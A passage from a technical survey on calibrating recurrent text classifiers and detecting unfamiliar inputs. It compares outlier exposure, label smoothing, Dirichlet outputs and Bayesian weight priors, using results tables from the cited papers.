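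| 99.99% | 0.50 | 0.0009 |

The reversed version hardly corrects the most extreme predictions, so a classifier that starts out very confident on outliers may take a long time to change.

The choice of outliers matters as much as the formula. Malinin explains that outliers far from the training data leave a loose boundary around that data, so the classifier can stay confident on unfamiliar inputs that lie closer. Outliers that overlap with the training data make the classifier uncertain about familiar inputs. For the film-review classifier, random strings of letters would be too far away, and a collection containing quotations from film critics would overlap.

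### Equal probabilities or class proportions

When the classes are balanced, an even split and the class proportions are the same target. But if 90% of film reviews are positive, a classifier that falls back on the class proportions gives an unfamiliar input such as a caption 90% confidence, and a detector that flags inputs below 80% confidence will miss it. Falling back on an even split gives 50%, which the detector catches, but this misstates how common the classes are.

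Which target is better depends on the input. Suppose a review is in a language the network has never read, so the network replaces every word with the "unknown" vector. The review has a correct label, but the network has no evidence about it. If reviews in that language are also 90% positive, answering "positive" with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and barely more than 50% confidence is about 40 points too low. No answer is correct for the caption, so 50% confidence is 50 points too high and 90% is 90 points too high.

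A detector can still find inputs that have fallen back on the class proportions if it measures the distance from those proportions instead of the confidence. The divergence here is KL(p ‖ r) with r = (0.9, 0.1), the score that helped the LSTM of Gangal and colleagues:

| Input | Probability of "positive" | Confidence | Divergence from 0.9/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Clearly positive review | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
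| Doubtful review, leaning negative | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The doubtful review looks the most suspicious of the three when judged by confidence, whereas the caption does when judged by divergence. But a familiar review that really has a 90% chance of being positive also has a divergence of zero, so the detector would flag it too.

Matching the score to the target can also help when the target is equal probabilities for all classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 200-class image classifier towards this target and compared two scores. The average AUROC was 0.922 for confidence and 0.955 for the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the prediction. The cross-entropy also accounts for how little probability the unlikely classes receive. With only two classes, the two scores rank inputs identically.

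### Pulling on familiar inputs

The simplest version needs no outliers because it pulls predictions on the training examples toward the prior. Label smoothing replaces each correct label with a mixture, for example 90% the correct label and 10% an even split across the classes. With two classes, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05, which the network matches with a logit gap of 2.94. Any larger gap on a training example increases the loss. The confidence penalty rewards high-entropy predictions directly. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) show in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* that this penalty corresponds to label smoothing with the direction of the KL divergence reversed.

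They also tried smoothing the targets towards class frequencies. If 90% of film reviews were positive, the same 10% mixture would give a positive review a target of 0.99 for its correct label and a negative review a target of 0.91, so the limit on confidence would be stricter for the rare class.

Pereyra and colleagues tested these methods on three LSTMs that make a prediction at every step. One predicts the next word of a text, another translates from English to German, and the third recognises speech sounds. All three also use dropout. Lower perplexity means a model predicts each word better, and higher BLEU means its translations agree more closely with human ones.

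| Task and measure | Dropout only | Smoothing, equal probabilities | Smoothing, frequencies | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| Translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.57 | 23.4 |
| Speech sounds, error rate | 23.2% | 21.6% | not reported | 22.0% |

Penalising confidence did not make these recurrent networks worse at familiar tasks and sometimes made them better. Using equal probabilities or frequencies as the prior made little difference. In next-word prediction, frequencies did slightly better on the test data and slightly worse on the validation data.

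These scores are not direct evidence about unfamiliar inputs, and there is reason to doubt that smoothing helps with them, because it pulls every training review towards the same logit gap, whether obvious or borderline. If the network had 99.9% confidence on a clear review and 98% on a caption, a detector could use the difference to tell them apart. After smoothing, both might end up near 95%. The pull has to be stronger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which requires a way to find or make unfamiliar inputs.

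### Generated outliers

*Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) makes them by adding noise to training inputs and asks for high-entropy predictions there. Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, train a second network, the generator, to look for places where the classifier is overconfident. The generator encodes a batch of training inputs as vectors, averages each vector with its nearest neighbours and decodes the result into an artificial input. Its loss has three parts, and the generator earns a low loss when

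- the classifier's prediction on the artificial input has low entropy, which suggests overconfidence;
- the artificial inputs are varied, so that they don't all land in one place;
- each artificial input stays close to the real inputs around it.

The generator and the classifier take turns. The classifier minimises its usual loss plus λ × KL(p(y | x̃) ‖ p(y)), where x̃ is an artificial input, p(y) is the prior over labels and

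λ = 1 − exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance from x̃ to the nearest real input and ℓ is a length the user tunes. The weight is 0.005 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 0.39 at ℓ and 0.86 at 2ℓ. The classifier can therefore stay confident near its training data.

In classification, the prior gives every class equal probability. Willette and colleagues found that directly raising the entropy reduced accuracy, so they gave the classifier an extra output that sets a temperature for each input. The classifier divides its logits by this temperature. Training pulls the temperature towards τ^λ, which is 1 next to the training data and approaches a chosen maximum τ far from them. The ordinary classification loss uses the logits before they are divided.

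They added the method to four ways of averaging predictions and tested it on distorted photographs from ten classes. SWAG and the rank-one network are approximate Bayesian networks.

| Base method | Accuracy, without and with | ECE, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at prediction time | 0.45; 0.45 | 0.38; 0.05 |
| Ensemble | 0.52; 0.48 | 0.26; 0.14 |
| Rank-one Bayesian network | 0.43; 0.45 | 0.06; 0.07 |
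| SWAG | 0.59; 0.59 | 0.10; 0.17 |

Training against generated inputs greatly reduced the ECE where it was high but increased it where it was low. It also lowered the ensemble's accuracy by four points. On distorted handwritten digits, the log loss fell for all four methods; with dropout, it fell from 2.36 to 1.20. On eight regression datasets, with whole clusters of data held out for testing, the method improved calibration in 22 of 32 comparisons. Removing the term in the generator's loss that targets overconfidence made little difference on most of these datasets, and Willette and colleagues call that term optional.

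Distorted photographs still have a correct label, so the results measure calibration under covariate shift and include no AUROC for inputs from unseen classes. The networks were small feed-forward and convolutional networks. In a recurrent classifier, the generator would most naturally produce final hidden states, just as Willette and colleagues generate image features instead of images. But like distance-aware weight priors, the method would then miss any caption that has the same final hidden state as a training review.

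Generating whole texts avoids this limit but is harder, because words are discrete and the generator cannot adjust them gradually. In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) therefore generate the compressed vectors of an autoencoder, which decodes them into sentences. One network learns to produce vectors that look like those of real requests, while a separate classifier steers it towards sentences that fit no single request type. They want outliers that share most of their wording with familiar requests, such as "Turn on the Bluetooth please" for a phone without Bluetooth. They report that training the intent classifier to make high-entropy predictions on these sentences improved detection on two datasets.

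### Real text as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues used a large collection of real data as outliers, and their experiments included recurrent classifiers. They trained two-layer GRUs for five passes through the data, then for two more with the penalty towards equal probabilities and γ = 1. The outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. The unfamiliar test texts came from ten other sources, and they did not tune the method to any of these.

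| Training data | AUROC, before and after | Familiar texts wrongly flagged when catching 90% of unfamiliar ones, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 0.827; 0.977 | 42.4%; 4.9% |
| Questions, 50 types | 0.821; 0.993 | 43.5%; 0.8% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 0.616; 0.893 | 74.9%; 27.3% |

These are by far the largest improvements from any training change to a recurrent classifier described so far. The film-review classifier remains the weakest. With one unfamiliar text for every five familiar ones, as in these tests, its false-alarm rate of 27.3% would mean that about 60% of its alarms were false.

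For film reviews, the AUROC rose from 0.585 to 0.883 on image captions and from 0.542 to 0.927 on restaurant reviews. (The scores for single sources average 0.901, the same as the result Hendrycks and colleagues give for outliers from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, so they probably come from that version.) The method is meant to lower confidence on inputs like captions, which have no correct label, but restaurant reviews do have one. So do the reviews in IMDB, a different collection of film reviews, on which the AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.859. The classifier now gives IMDB reviews less confidence than its own test reviews in most comparisons, although both have the same subject and the same two classes. This raises the detection score, but whether it is an improvement depends on how accurate the classifier is on IMDB, which the experiment did not measure.

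The result for newsgroups raises a similar doubt, because the classifier may have learned partly from differences in formatting between the collections. One of the ten unfamiliar sources also consists of newsgroup posts, and the AUROC on it rose from 0.831 to 0.987. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about such shortcuts. They found that detection improved significantly when they processed the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the training data, because without this processing the network can use easy clues to where a text came from.

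The loss of accuracy seems to be small, but the evidence for recurrent networks is limited. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the penalty so that its effect on accuracy was negligible, and they give no accuracy figures for the GRUs. For an image classifier with ten classes, the error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27% after further training with outliers. When they included the outliers from the start, the error rate was 4.26%.

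They measured calibration only on images. Half of the images were unfamiliar, and every answer on those counted as wrong. For the same ten classes, temperature scaling alone left a calibration error of 19.4%, measured with a version of the ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Training with outliers before scaling reduced the error to 9.3%. They reduced it further, to 6.7%, by rescaling the confidence c to (c − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, so that an even split gives a confidence of zero. This suits inputs that have no correct answer, but on a familiar two-class input it lowers a well-calibrated confidence of 90% to 80%.

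How much the method depends on the outliers is clearest from the image experiments:

- Noisy copies of the training images did not help, because the classifier memorised the pattern of the noise.
- Images from a generator raised the AUROC for the ten-class photographs from 0.881 to 0.896, while real and varied images raised it to 0.972.
- With 10 classes of outliers the AUPR was 78.5%, with 30 it was 85.1%, and with 50 it was 85.3%, so variety helps up to a point.
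- On unseen classes that closely resemble the familiar ones, the method did almost nothing. A classifier for 365 kinds of scene went from 0.615 to 0.631 on 69 further kinds.

For text, replacing Wikipedia with Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC on film reviews only from 0.893 to 0.901. An operator may not need to guess exactly which texts will arrive, as long as the outliers are varied and written in ordinary language. The result for scenes suggests that a neutral plot summary, for example, would be much harder to detect with a film-review classifier, because it shares most of its vocabulary with the reviews.

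### Counting evidence with a Dirichlet distribution

A classifier that outputs a Dirichlet distribution can fall back on the class proportions and still show that it has no evidence. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the usual design. The softmax gives way to a function that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class, and the parameters α_k are the prior counts plus this evidence. With prior counts of 1 for each of K classes,

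α_k = 1 + e_k, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. To use the 90/10 proportions as the prior, one can divide the two prior counts into 1.8 and 0.2:

| Input | Evidence for "positive" and "negative" | α | Probability of "positive" | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0; 0 | 1.8; 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Mostly positive review | 43.2; 4.8 | 45; 5 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
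| Clearly positive review | 48; 0 | 49.8; 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.04 |

The caption and the mostly positive review have the same class probabilities but different values of u. *A Variational Dirichlet Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2018) uses the entropy of the whole Dirichlet distribution to make the same kind of distinction between images.

All of this depends on the network outputting no evidence for the caption, which the usual losses do not ensure. Suppose the training data contain a group of reviews that the network cannot tell apart, 90% of them positive. A common loss is the average of −log p over the Dirichlet distribution, which for the correct class c is ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function similar to the logarithm. If the network gets the proportions right, the average loss on this group is 0.383 for S = 10, 0.330 for S = 100, and approaches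 0.325 as S grows. More evidence always lowers the loss, whether the group contains ten reviews or ten thousand. Without its penalty term, the squared-error loss in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) has the same property. The "evidence" therefore doesn't measure the number of similar training examples, and on an unfamiliar input it depends on how the network extrapolates. This fits the synthetic test by Grefsrud and colleagues, in which an evidential network still gave one class a probability of about 0.9 far from the data.

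One response is to train the evidence on outliers. Prior Networks, which Malinin developed with Mark Gales, learn to output a concentrated Dirichlet distribution for familiar inputs and a flat one for outliers. In his thesis, Malinin reports that they detected unfamiliar images better than averaging with dropout, but he used only baseline uncertainty methods on the speech models. *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) summarises a variant in which the network estimates how much more probable an input is under each class than under a distribution of generated outliers. This gives the evidence a definite meaning, since it is close to zero when the input is more probable under the outlier distribution. Both methods still depend on well-chosen outliers.

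The alternative is a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet distribution back towards the prior counts. It keeps the evidence finite without any outliers, but the amount of evidence the network outputs then depends partly on the penalty's strength, which the user has to tune. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) instead estimates the Dirichlet parameters from the spread of predictions under dropout. It tests this method on tabular and image data and leaves imbalanced datasets, where the choice of prior counts matters most, to future work.

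### Dirichlet outputs in recurrent networks

Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann (2019), in *Uncertainty on Asynchronous Time Event Prediction*, combine an RNN with a Dirichlet distribution to predict the next event in a sequence, such as which room of a house someone will use next. The answer depends on the waiting time τ since the last event. From the RNN's hidden state, a further network computes a set of bell-shaped curves N_j over time for each class c, with weights w_j:

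log α_c(τ) = Σ_j w_j × N_j(τ) + ν

With ν = 0, every α_c returns to 1 at waiting times where the curves are close to zero. With two classes, if the curves for "kitchen" add up to 3 around lunchtime and those for the other class add up to 0, the parameters are 20.1 and 1, and the probability of "kitchen" is 95%. At a waiting time far from every curve, both parameters are 1 and the probability is 50%. Because the sum is the logarithm of α, evidence multiplies the prior count here instead of adding to it.

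Training could still place curves at times without data, so Biloš and colleagues add a penalty across the whole time range that pulls the variance of the class probabilities towards that of a flat Dirichlet distribution. The penalty requires no outlier data. But the design guarantees a return to the prior only at waiting times far from the curves. The RNN outputs the curves' positions, so an unfamiliar sequence of events can still produce a confident prediction at an ordinary waiting time.

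*Modeling Token-level Uncertainty to Learn Unknown Concepts in SLU* (Shen, Chen and Jin, 2020) presents the Calibrated Dirichlet Prior RNN, which labels each word of a request to a voice assistant and is meant to notice names it does not know. In the paper's example, "Reserve at Mario's Italiano for 1 pm", a tagger labels "Mario's" as a game and "Italiano" as a country. If the tagger were highly uncertain about these two words, the assistant could ask what "Mario's Italiano" is and still understand the time.

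Shen and colleagues start from an ordinary softmax network, which can be treated as a Dirichlet model with α_k = exp(s_k) because the mean of that distribution is exactly the softmax output. The network can then be trained on familiar data alone, but this training does not determine the overall level of the logits or, therefore, the amount of evidence. Logits of 3.9 and 0 give the same 98% probability as logits of 1.9 and −2, but the Dirichlet parameters sum to 50.4 for the first pair and 6.8 for the second. They therefore add a second training task that learns a matrix to adjust the parameters. They call this adjustment "calibrated", but it is meant to separate familiar concepts from unfamiliar ones, not to match confidence to accuracy. They report improvements of up to 8.18% over earlier methods on three datasets of requests with unseen concepts.

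## Experiments with priors on the weights

A prior on the weights can be used without outlier examples. It affects predictions on every input by influencing which networks remain plausible after training. In theory, a prior on the recurrent weights can also separate texts that share a hidden state, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty training an LSTM with a learned distribution over all its weights.

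### Bayes by Backprop for a recurrent network

Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs this way on larger tasks. They adapted Bayes by Backprop, a method that learns a mean μ and a spread σ for every weight instead of a single value. One training step works as follows:

1. For each weight, draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and set the weight to μ + σε.
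2. Run a batch of sequences through the network, with the same weights at every word.
3. Compute the slope of the prediction loss with respect to each weight, as in ordinary training.
4. Add the slope of a penalty for the distance between the learned distribution and the prior.
5. Adjust every μ and σ, then draw new random numbers for the next batch.

With q for the learned distribution over the weights w, the loss is

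L = E_q[−log p(y | x, w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

For a single weight and a normal prior with spread s around zero, the penalty equals

log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − 1/2

With s = 1, the penalty for a weight with mean 0.5 is 1.93 if its spread is 0.1, but only 0.125 if its spread is 1. A narrow distribution is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the predictions on the training data by more than it increases the penalty. If those predictions do not depend on a weight, its distribution returns to the prior.

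A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so each weight is a single unknown however long the sequence is. Fortunato and colleagues conclude that the sampled weights must stay fixed throughout a sequence and that the penalty on each weight counts once, not once per step. If it counted at every step of a 233-word review, the penalty on the narrow weight above would rise from 1.93 to about 450, and the weight's distribution would hardly move away from the prior. Training uses small batches of text cut into pieces, so each piece carries an equal share of the penalty, which is 1/1,000 for 50 batches of 20 pieces.

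Keeping the draw fixed across words also means the sampled networks can disagree more. Suppose one draw shifts the logit gap towards "negative" by 0.05 at every word. If the network forgets nothing, the total shift after 100 words is 5. If the program drew new weights at each word, shifts of the same size but random sign would typically add up to only 0.5.

The prior is a mixture of two normal distributions, both centred on zero:

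p(w) = π × Normal(w; 0, σ_1²) + (1 − π) × Normal(w; 0, σ_2²)

Fortunato and colleagues used a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow distribution. They tried spreads of 0.14 to 1 for the wide part and 0.0003 to 0.0025 for the narrow part, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the probability in the wide part. Under this prior, some weights are expected to matter and the rest to be practically zero. After training, they could remove about 80% of the weights with little effect on the predictions. They chose the mixture by tuning the network for its ordinary task, so they calibrated the prior for familiar text.

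### Uncertainty on reversed text

That task was to predict the next word in newspaper text (the Penn Treebank) with a two-layer LSTM:

| Model | Perplexity on test text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 114.5 |
| LSTM with dropout | 82.1 |
| Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian LSTM, based on dropout | 79.0 |
| LSTM with Bayes by Backprop | 75.5 |

The weight prior improved performance on familiar text, but the first implementation ran at only 0.7 times the original speed. To test uncertainty on unfamiliar input, Fortunato and colleagues reversed the word order of the whole test set, about 80,000 words, so that it began "us with here them see not may we". They then measured how much the average entropy of the predictions rose, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

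| Model | Rise in entropy per word |
|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, average of ten draws | about 0.67 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mean weights only | just under 0.65 |
| Dropout LSTM, average over random masks | under 0.58 |
| Dropout LSTM, dropout switched off | under 0.62 |

The Bayesian LSTM became more uncertain than the dropout LSTM, but averaging over several draws of the weights contributed only about 0.02 nats. A single network with the mean weights already has most of the advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the regularising effect of the training rather than from disagreement between networks. With dropout, averaging made the rise in uncertainty smaller.

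The mean-weight network had an entropy of 4.48 nats on the reversed text, equivalent to choosing among 88 equally likely words, compared with about 46 on the normal text. Word frequencies alone would give 6.33 nats, or about 560 words, so the network still made fairly specific predictions about the reversed text. Fortunato and colleagues interpret a larger rise in entropy as better calibration. However, they measured only entropy in this test, not how often the predictions on reversed text were right, so we cannot tell whether the network was uncertain enough. The test also concerns language modelling, where the next word in reversed text is still in the vocabulary, whereas a classifier that reads a caption has to recognise that none of its classes applies.

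The comparison with dropout depends on how the network applies it. The dropout LSTM here randomly switches off connections between layers, but not the connections that carry the state from one word to the next. If each pattern of switched-off units, called a mask, counts as one draw of the weights, the argument for fixed draws also applies to dropout. The mask should then stay the same for the whole sequence, because changing it at every word mixes many networks as the model reads one sequence.

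### What the usual normal prior assumes

Many Bayesian networks use a simpler prior than this mixture, a normal distribution with the same variance for every weight. Its effect on confidence is easiest to calculate in the last layer. In the earlier LSTM with 128 units, the squared hidden-state entries add up to 64. If every output weight has a prior variance of 1, the logit gap between two classes has a standard deviation of 11.3, and 73% of networks drawn from the prior classify the text with more than 98% confidence. With a variance of 1/40, the standard deviation is 1.8 and the share falls to 3%, although the average prediction is 50/50 in both cases.

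A prior's average prediction can be spread evenly across the classes even when individual networks make extreme predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found this in a convolutional classifier of photographs in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They drew weights from a normal prior with variance 1 and ran the training images through each resulting network. A typical network gave high probability to the same few classes whatever the image, while the average over 100 networks was close to even. The prior therefore favours functions that nearly ignore the input, although it seems well calibrated on average.

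Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether the resulting posterior makes good predictions. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

This temperature applies to the distribution over weights, not to the logits. At T = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and a posterior with T below 1 is called "cold". At T = 0.1, every training example counts ten times. Suppose the training data contain ten reviews that the network cannot tell apart, nine of them positive, and that the prior makes every proportion equally likely. Bayes' rule gives an estimated proportion of positive reviews of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Lowering T to 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.89, closer to the observed 0.90, and reduces the standard deviation to 0.03.

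If the model and its prior were right, overcounting the data should not help. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews cut to 100 words, with 20,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Their classifier was a CNN-LSTM, in which a convolutional layer processes short runs of words and passes the result to an LSTM. Predictions were best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2, while the posterior at T = 1 did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. The comparison favored the single network, because they reported its best test score from any pass through the data.

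They checked their sampling method and concluded that it was accurate enough, which left the prior as the main suspected cause. With fewer training reviews, when the prior matters most, the posterior at T = 1 deteriorated faster than the single network. The photograph classifier showed the opposite pattern, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Changing the prior variance did not remove the advantage of cold posteriors on photographs.

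### The posterior sampled more exactly

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the film-review experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle, moves the particle across the posterior in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. If it runs for long enough, it samples from the exact posterior. Each sample for the CNN-LSTM took 24,836 steps, and each step required a pass through all the training reviews. Three runs of 450 samples each add up to about 33 million passes, so the method is useful for research but needs far too much computation for ordinary use.

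The results contradicted those of Wenzel and colleagues. Accuracy and log loss were best at T = 1, where the Bayesian average outperformed a single network and an ensemble. Colder posteriors slightly improved the ECE but no other metric.

For photographs, Izmailov and colleagues attribute the earlier result to data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. The benefit of cooling disappeared when they switched augmentation off. Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. The remaining differences between the two film-review experiments are the sampling method and the prior variance, which was 1 in the first and 1/40 in the second. The last-layer calculation suggests that this change in variance could matter a lot, but Izmailov and colleagues found similar performance over a wide range of variances.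 The cause of the disagreement on film reviews is still unclear.

They also changed the shape of the prior on the CNN-LSTM's weights. The logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so it allows more large weights.

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | Average log-probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two normals | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
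| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The shape of the prior made little difference on familiar reviews. With 25,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the differences in accuracy are too small to show which prior is best.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest why even a very wide prior may do no harm. Such a prior may make nearly every sampled network overconfident, but the average of their predictions can still be well calibrated if the networks disagree. For example, if eight of ten networks call a review negative with 98% confidence and the other two call it positive with 98% confidence, the average probability of "negative" is 79%. Averaging likewise helps on a caption only if the networks disagree.

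They did not test this on the film-review classifier. On a photograph classifier, using the Bayesian average's confidence to detect images from 100 other classes gave an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.853 for an ensemble. On images of house numbers, the Bayesian average scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised detector that uses the network's internal features did better on both, scoring 0.882 on the 100 other classes and 0.991 on house numbers.

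Distorted photographs were a larger problem for the Bayesian average, which did worse on them than every tested method that needed less computation. At strong distortions, even a single ordinary network did better. Lowering the temperature of the posterior helped considerably. The average was computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the posterior more closely than the other methods, so poor approximation is an unlikely explanation. The prior and the architecture are more plausible causes.

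### Priors that favour confidence

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, observe that almost all labels in standard image datasets are correct. A Bayesian classifier may still treat some of them as noise and fit the training data too loosely, especially with data augmentation. Cooling the posterior corrects this, and they looked for a prior that does the same at T = 1.

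A wider normal prior did not work. In the convolutional network, the spread of the prior completely determined the network's confidence before training but had almost no effect on it after training. With a cold posterior, a prior confidence of about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, could become a posterior confidence of 99%. So choosing a weight variance that gives reasonable confidence before training does not guarantee reasonable confidence afterwards.

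Marek and colleagues therefore add a prior on the predicted class probabilities p_k for each training image:

log prior = (α − 1) × Σ_k max(log p_k, v) + constant

Without the limit v (for example, −10), this prior is a Dirichlet distribution with equal parameters. The limit is necessary because the density would otherwise grow without bound as a class probability approached zero, leaving no valid posterior over the weights. Values of α below 1 favour confident predictions. With two classes and α = 0.5, a 98/2 prediction has 3.5 times the prior density of a 60/40 prediction, whichever class leads. Lowering α from 1 raised accuracy from 88% to 99% on training images and from 89% to almost 94% on test images, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. With α below 0.8, training worked only if it started from a network that already classified every training image correctly, because the prior could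 strengthen wrong predictions from a random start.

A prior that improves the fit to clean labels thus raises confidence, whereas a classifier should be less confident when it reads captions. These aims do not directly conflict, because they concern different inputs and this prior applies only at the training inputs. But the same weights process both sets of inputs. If training doubles all the output weights to make the classifier more confident on film reviews, it also doubles the logit gap for every caption.

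The formula also allows a different α for outliers. With α above 1 and no limit v, the negative logarithm of the prior for an outlier is

K × (α − 1) × KL(U ‖ p) + constant

This is the penalty towards equal probabilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used to train their GRUs. With two classes and equal numbers of outliers and familiar examples, α = 1.5 corresponds to a penalty weight γ of 1. A Bayesian classifier could in principle use α = 0.5 for film reviews and α = 1.5 for Wikipedia sentences, but it would need outliers again. Marek and colleagues developed their prior to improve accuracy on familiar photographs and did not propose combining the two values of α.

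### Priors compared on unknown classes

In *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, Silvestro and Andermann (2020) compared weight priors by testing networks on inputs from classes left out of training. They used small, fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers, none of them recurrent, and sampled the posterior with a Monte Carlo method. The data were chemical measurements of wines, influenza virus genes, an artificial dataset with overlapping classes, and 1,000 handwritten digits. They converted each virus gene from a sequence into the frequencies of its three-letter combinations, which discards most of the order that an RNN would use.

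The networks accepted a prediction if its posterior probability exceeded 0.95. Each cell gives the share of familiar inputs accepted with the right label, followed by the share of unknown inputs accepted with any label:

| Data | Uniform prior | Normal | Truncated Cauchy | Laplace | Ordinary network with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines | 100%; 4.2% | 95.4%; 6.3% | 98.5%; 8.3% | 95.4%; 4.2% | 100%; 31.3% |
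| Influenza viruses | 98.9%; 1.4% | 99.7%; 4.0% | 99.4%; 0.2% | 99.5%; <0.1% | 97.7%; 33.2% |
| Artificial data | 59.8%; 22.8% | 60.0%; 15.2% | 56.4%; 13.3% | 57.5%; 14.8% | 68.1%; 62.6% |
| Digits | 53.5%; 9.8% | 49.0%; 4.7% | 50.1%; 5.7% | 49.9%; 6.1% | 30.6%; 30.3% |

On the virus data, the normal prior accepted at least 40 times as many unknown inputs as the Laplace prior, although the two were almost equally good on familiar viruses. The wine differences are less meaningful, because 4.2% and 8.3% are only two and four of the 48 wines. No prior was best on every dataset, but all four accepted far fewer unknown inputs than dropout.

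Silvestro and Andermann also ranked the priors by their share of confident right answers on familiar inputs minus their share of confident wrong ones. On three of the four datasets, the prior with the best score accepted the most unknown inputs. Tuning a weight prior on familiar validation data can therefore select the worst prior for detecting unknown inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues avoided this risk by including random noise when they chose their prior variance.

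A weight prior can also create an unintended class prior. Silvestro and Andermann sampled networks from each prior without using any training labels and found that the networks gave a virus unequal probabilities for the five classes. They corrected for this with the Bayes factor, which is the odds of a class after training divided by its odds before training. With five classes, a posterior probability of 0.93 gives a Bayes factor of 53 if the class started at 0.20, but 252 if it started at 0.05. Accepting only predictions with a Bayes factor above 150 reduced the share of unknown wines accepted to zero under every prior, but it also reduced the share of familiar wines correctly accepted by 12 to 19 percentage points.

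### A prior that changes during the sequence

All the priors so far apply to weights that stay the same throughout a sequence. Coscia, Welling and colleagues (2025), in *BARNN*, present a method for turning any recurrent network into a Bayesian one whose weights, and the prior on them, change at every step. At step t, the weights of a layer are

w_t = α_t Ω (1 + ε)

Here Ω contains the layer's trained weights, ε is normally distributed noise, and α_t is a positive number shared by the whole layer. A small additional network computes α_t from the previous input and the hidden state. Each weight's mean and spread have the same size, so a trained weight of 0.2 with α_t = 0.5 gives a mean and a spread of 0.1 each.

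The prior for the same step is

w_t ~ Normal(β_t Ω, (γ_t Ω)²)

where β_t is the average of α_t over the training sequences in a batch and γ_t is the square root of the average of α_t². It approximates the average of the weight distributions that the training sequences produce at that step. Coscia and colleagues prove that this average is the best prior for their training objective. If α_t is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for three sequences, β_t is 0.5 and γ_t is 0.507. The penalty per weight is 0.07 for the first sequence and almost zero for the second.

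Such a prior is calibrated to the training sequences and contains no information about unfamiliar ones. The penalty also does not depend on Ω, so unlike a normal prior centred on zero, it does not discourage large weights, which can produce large logits.

Coscia and colleagues report well-calibrated uncertainty, but they measured calibration only on numerical predictions, where the ECE compares predicted quantiles with the share of true values below them:

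| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing sums of sine waves | Feed-forward | ECE 0.049; with a prior that does not change over time, 0.050; with the better dropout rate, 0.068 |
| Simulating three physical equations | Fourier neural operator | ECE 0.05, 0.04 and 0.10; best other method for each, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.11 |
| Generating molecules written as text | LSTM | 95.1% valid molecules; 94.6% with dropout, 93.0% for a plain LSTM |

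The changing prior improved the log loss on the sine waves, but the difference in ECE was much smaller than the variation between runs. The test simulations ran more than twice as long as the training simulations, so they required some extrapolation. The only recurrent network was the LSTM that generated molecules, and its tests measured the quality of the molecules, not calibration. None of the tasks was classification with unfamiliar inputs.

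BARNN could have two weaknesses as a film-review classifier. Its additional network computes α_t from the hidden state and the latest word, so a caption that reaches a familiar state and continues with familiar words would get the same spread as a review. BARNN also draws new noise at every word, so the random shifts would partly cancel over a long text and repeated readings would disagree less.

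## Experiments that measure accuracy, calibration and detection together

BARNN randomises the weights at every word. Wang and colleagues proposed ST-τ, a network that keeps its weights fixed and randomises the hidden state instead. ST-τ has no weight prior, but they compared it with an LSTM trained by Bayes by Backprop and measured classification error, calibration and detection. Most of the experiments described so far leave out at least one of these three measures, so they cannot show whether a gain in one comes with a loss in the others.

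### Sampling the hidden state

In ST-τ, the hidden state moves among a small number of learned states. At each word, the network

1. computes a new hidden state from the old one and the word, as usual;
2. compares the result with each learned state, which gives one score per state;
3. adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature τ and applies the softmax to get one weight per state;
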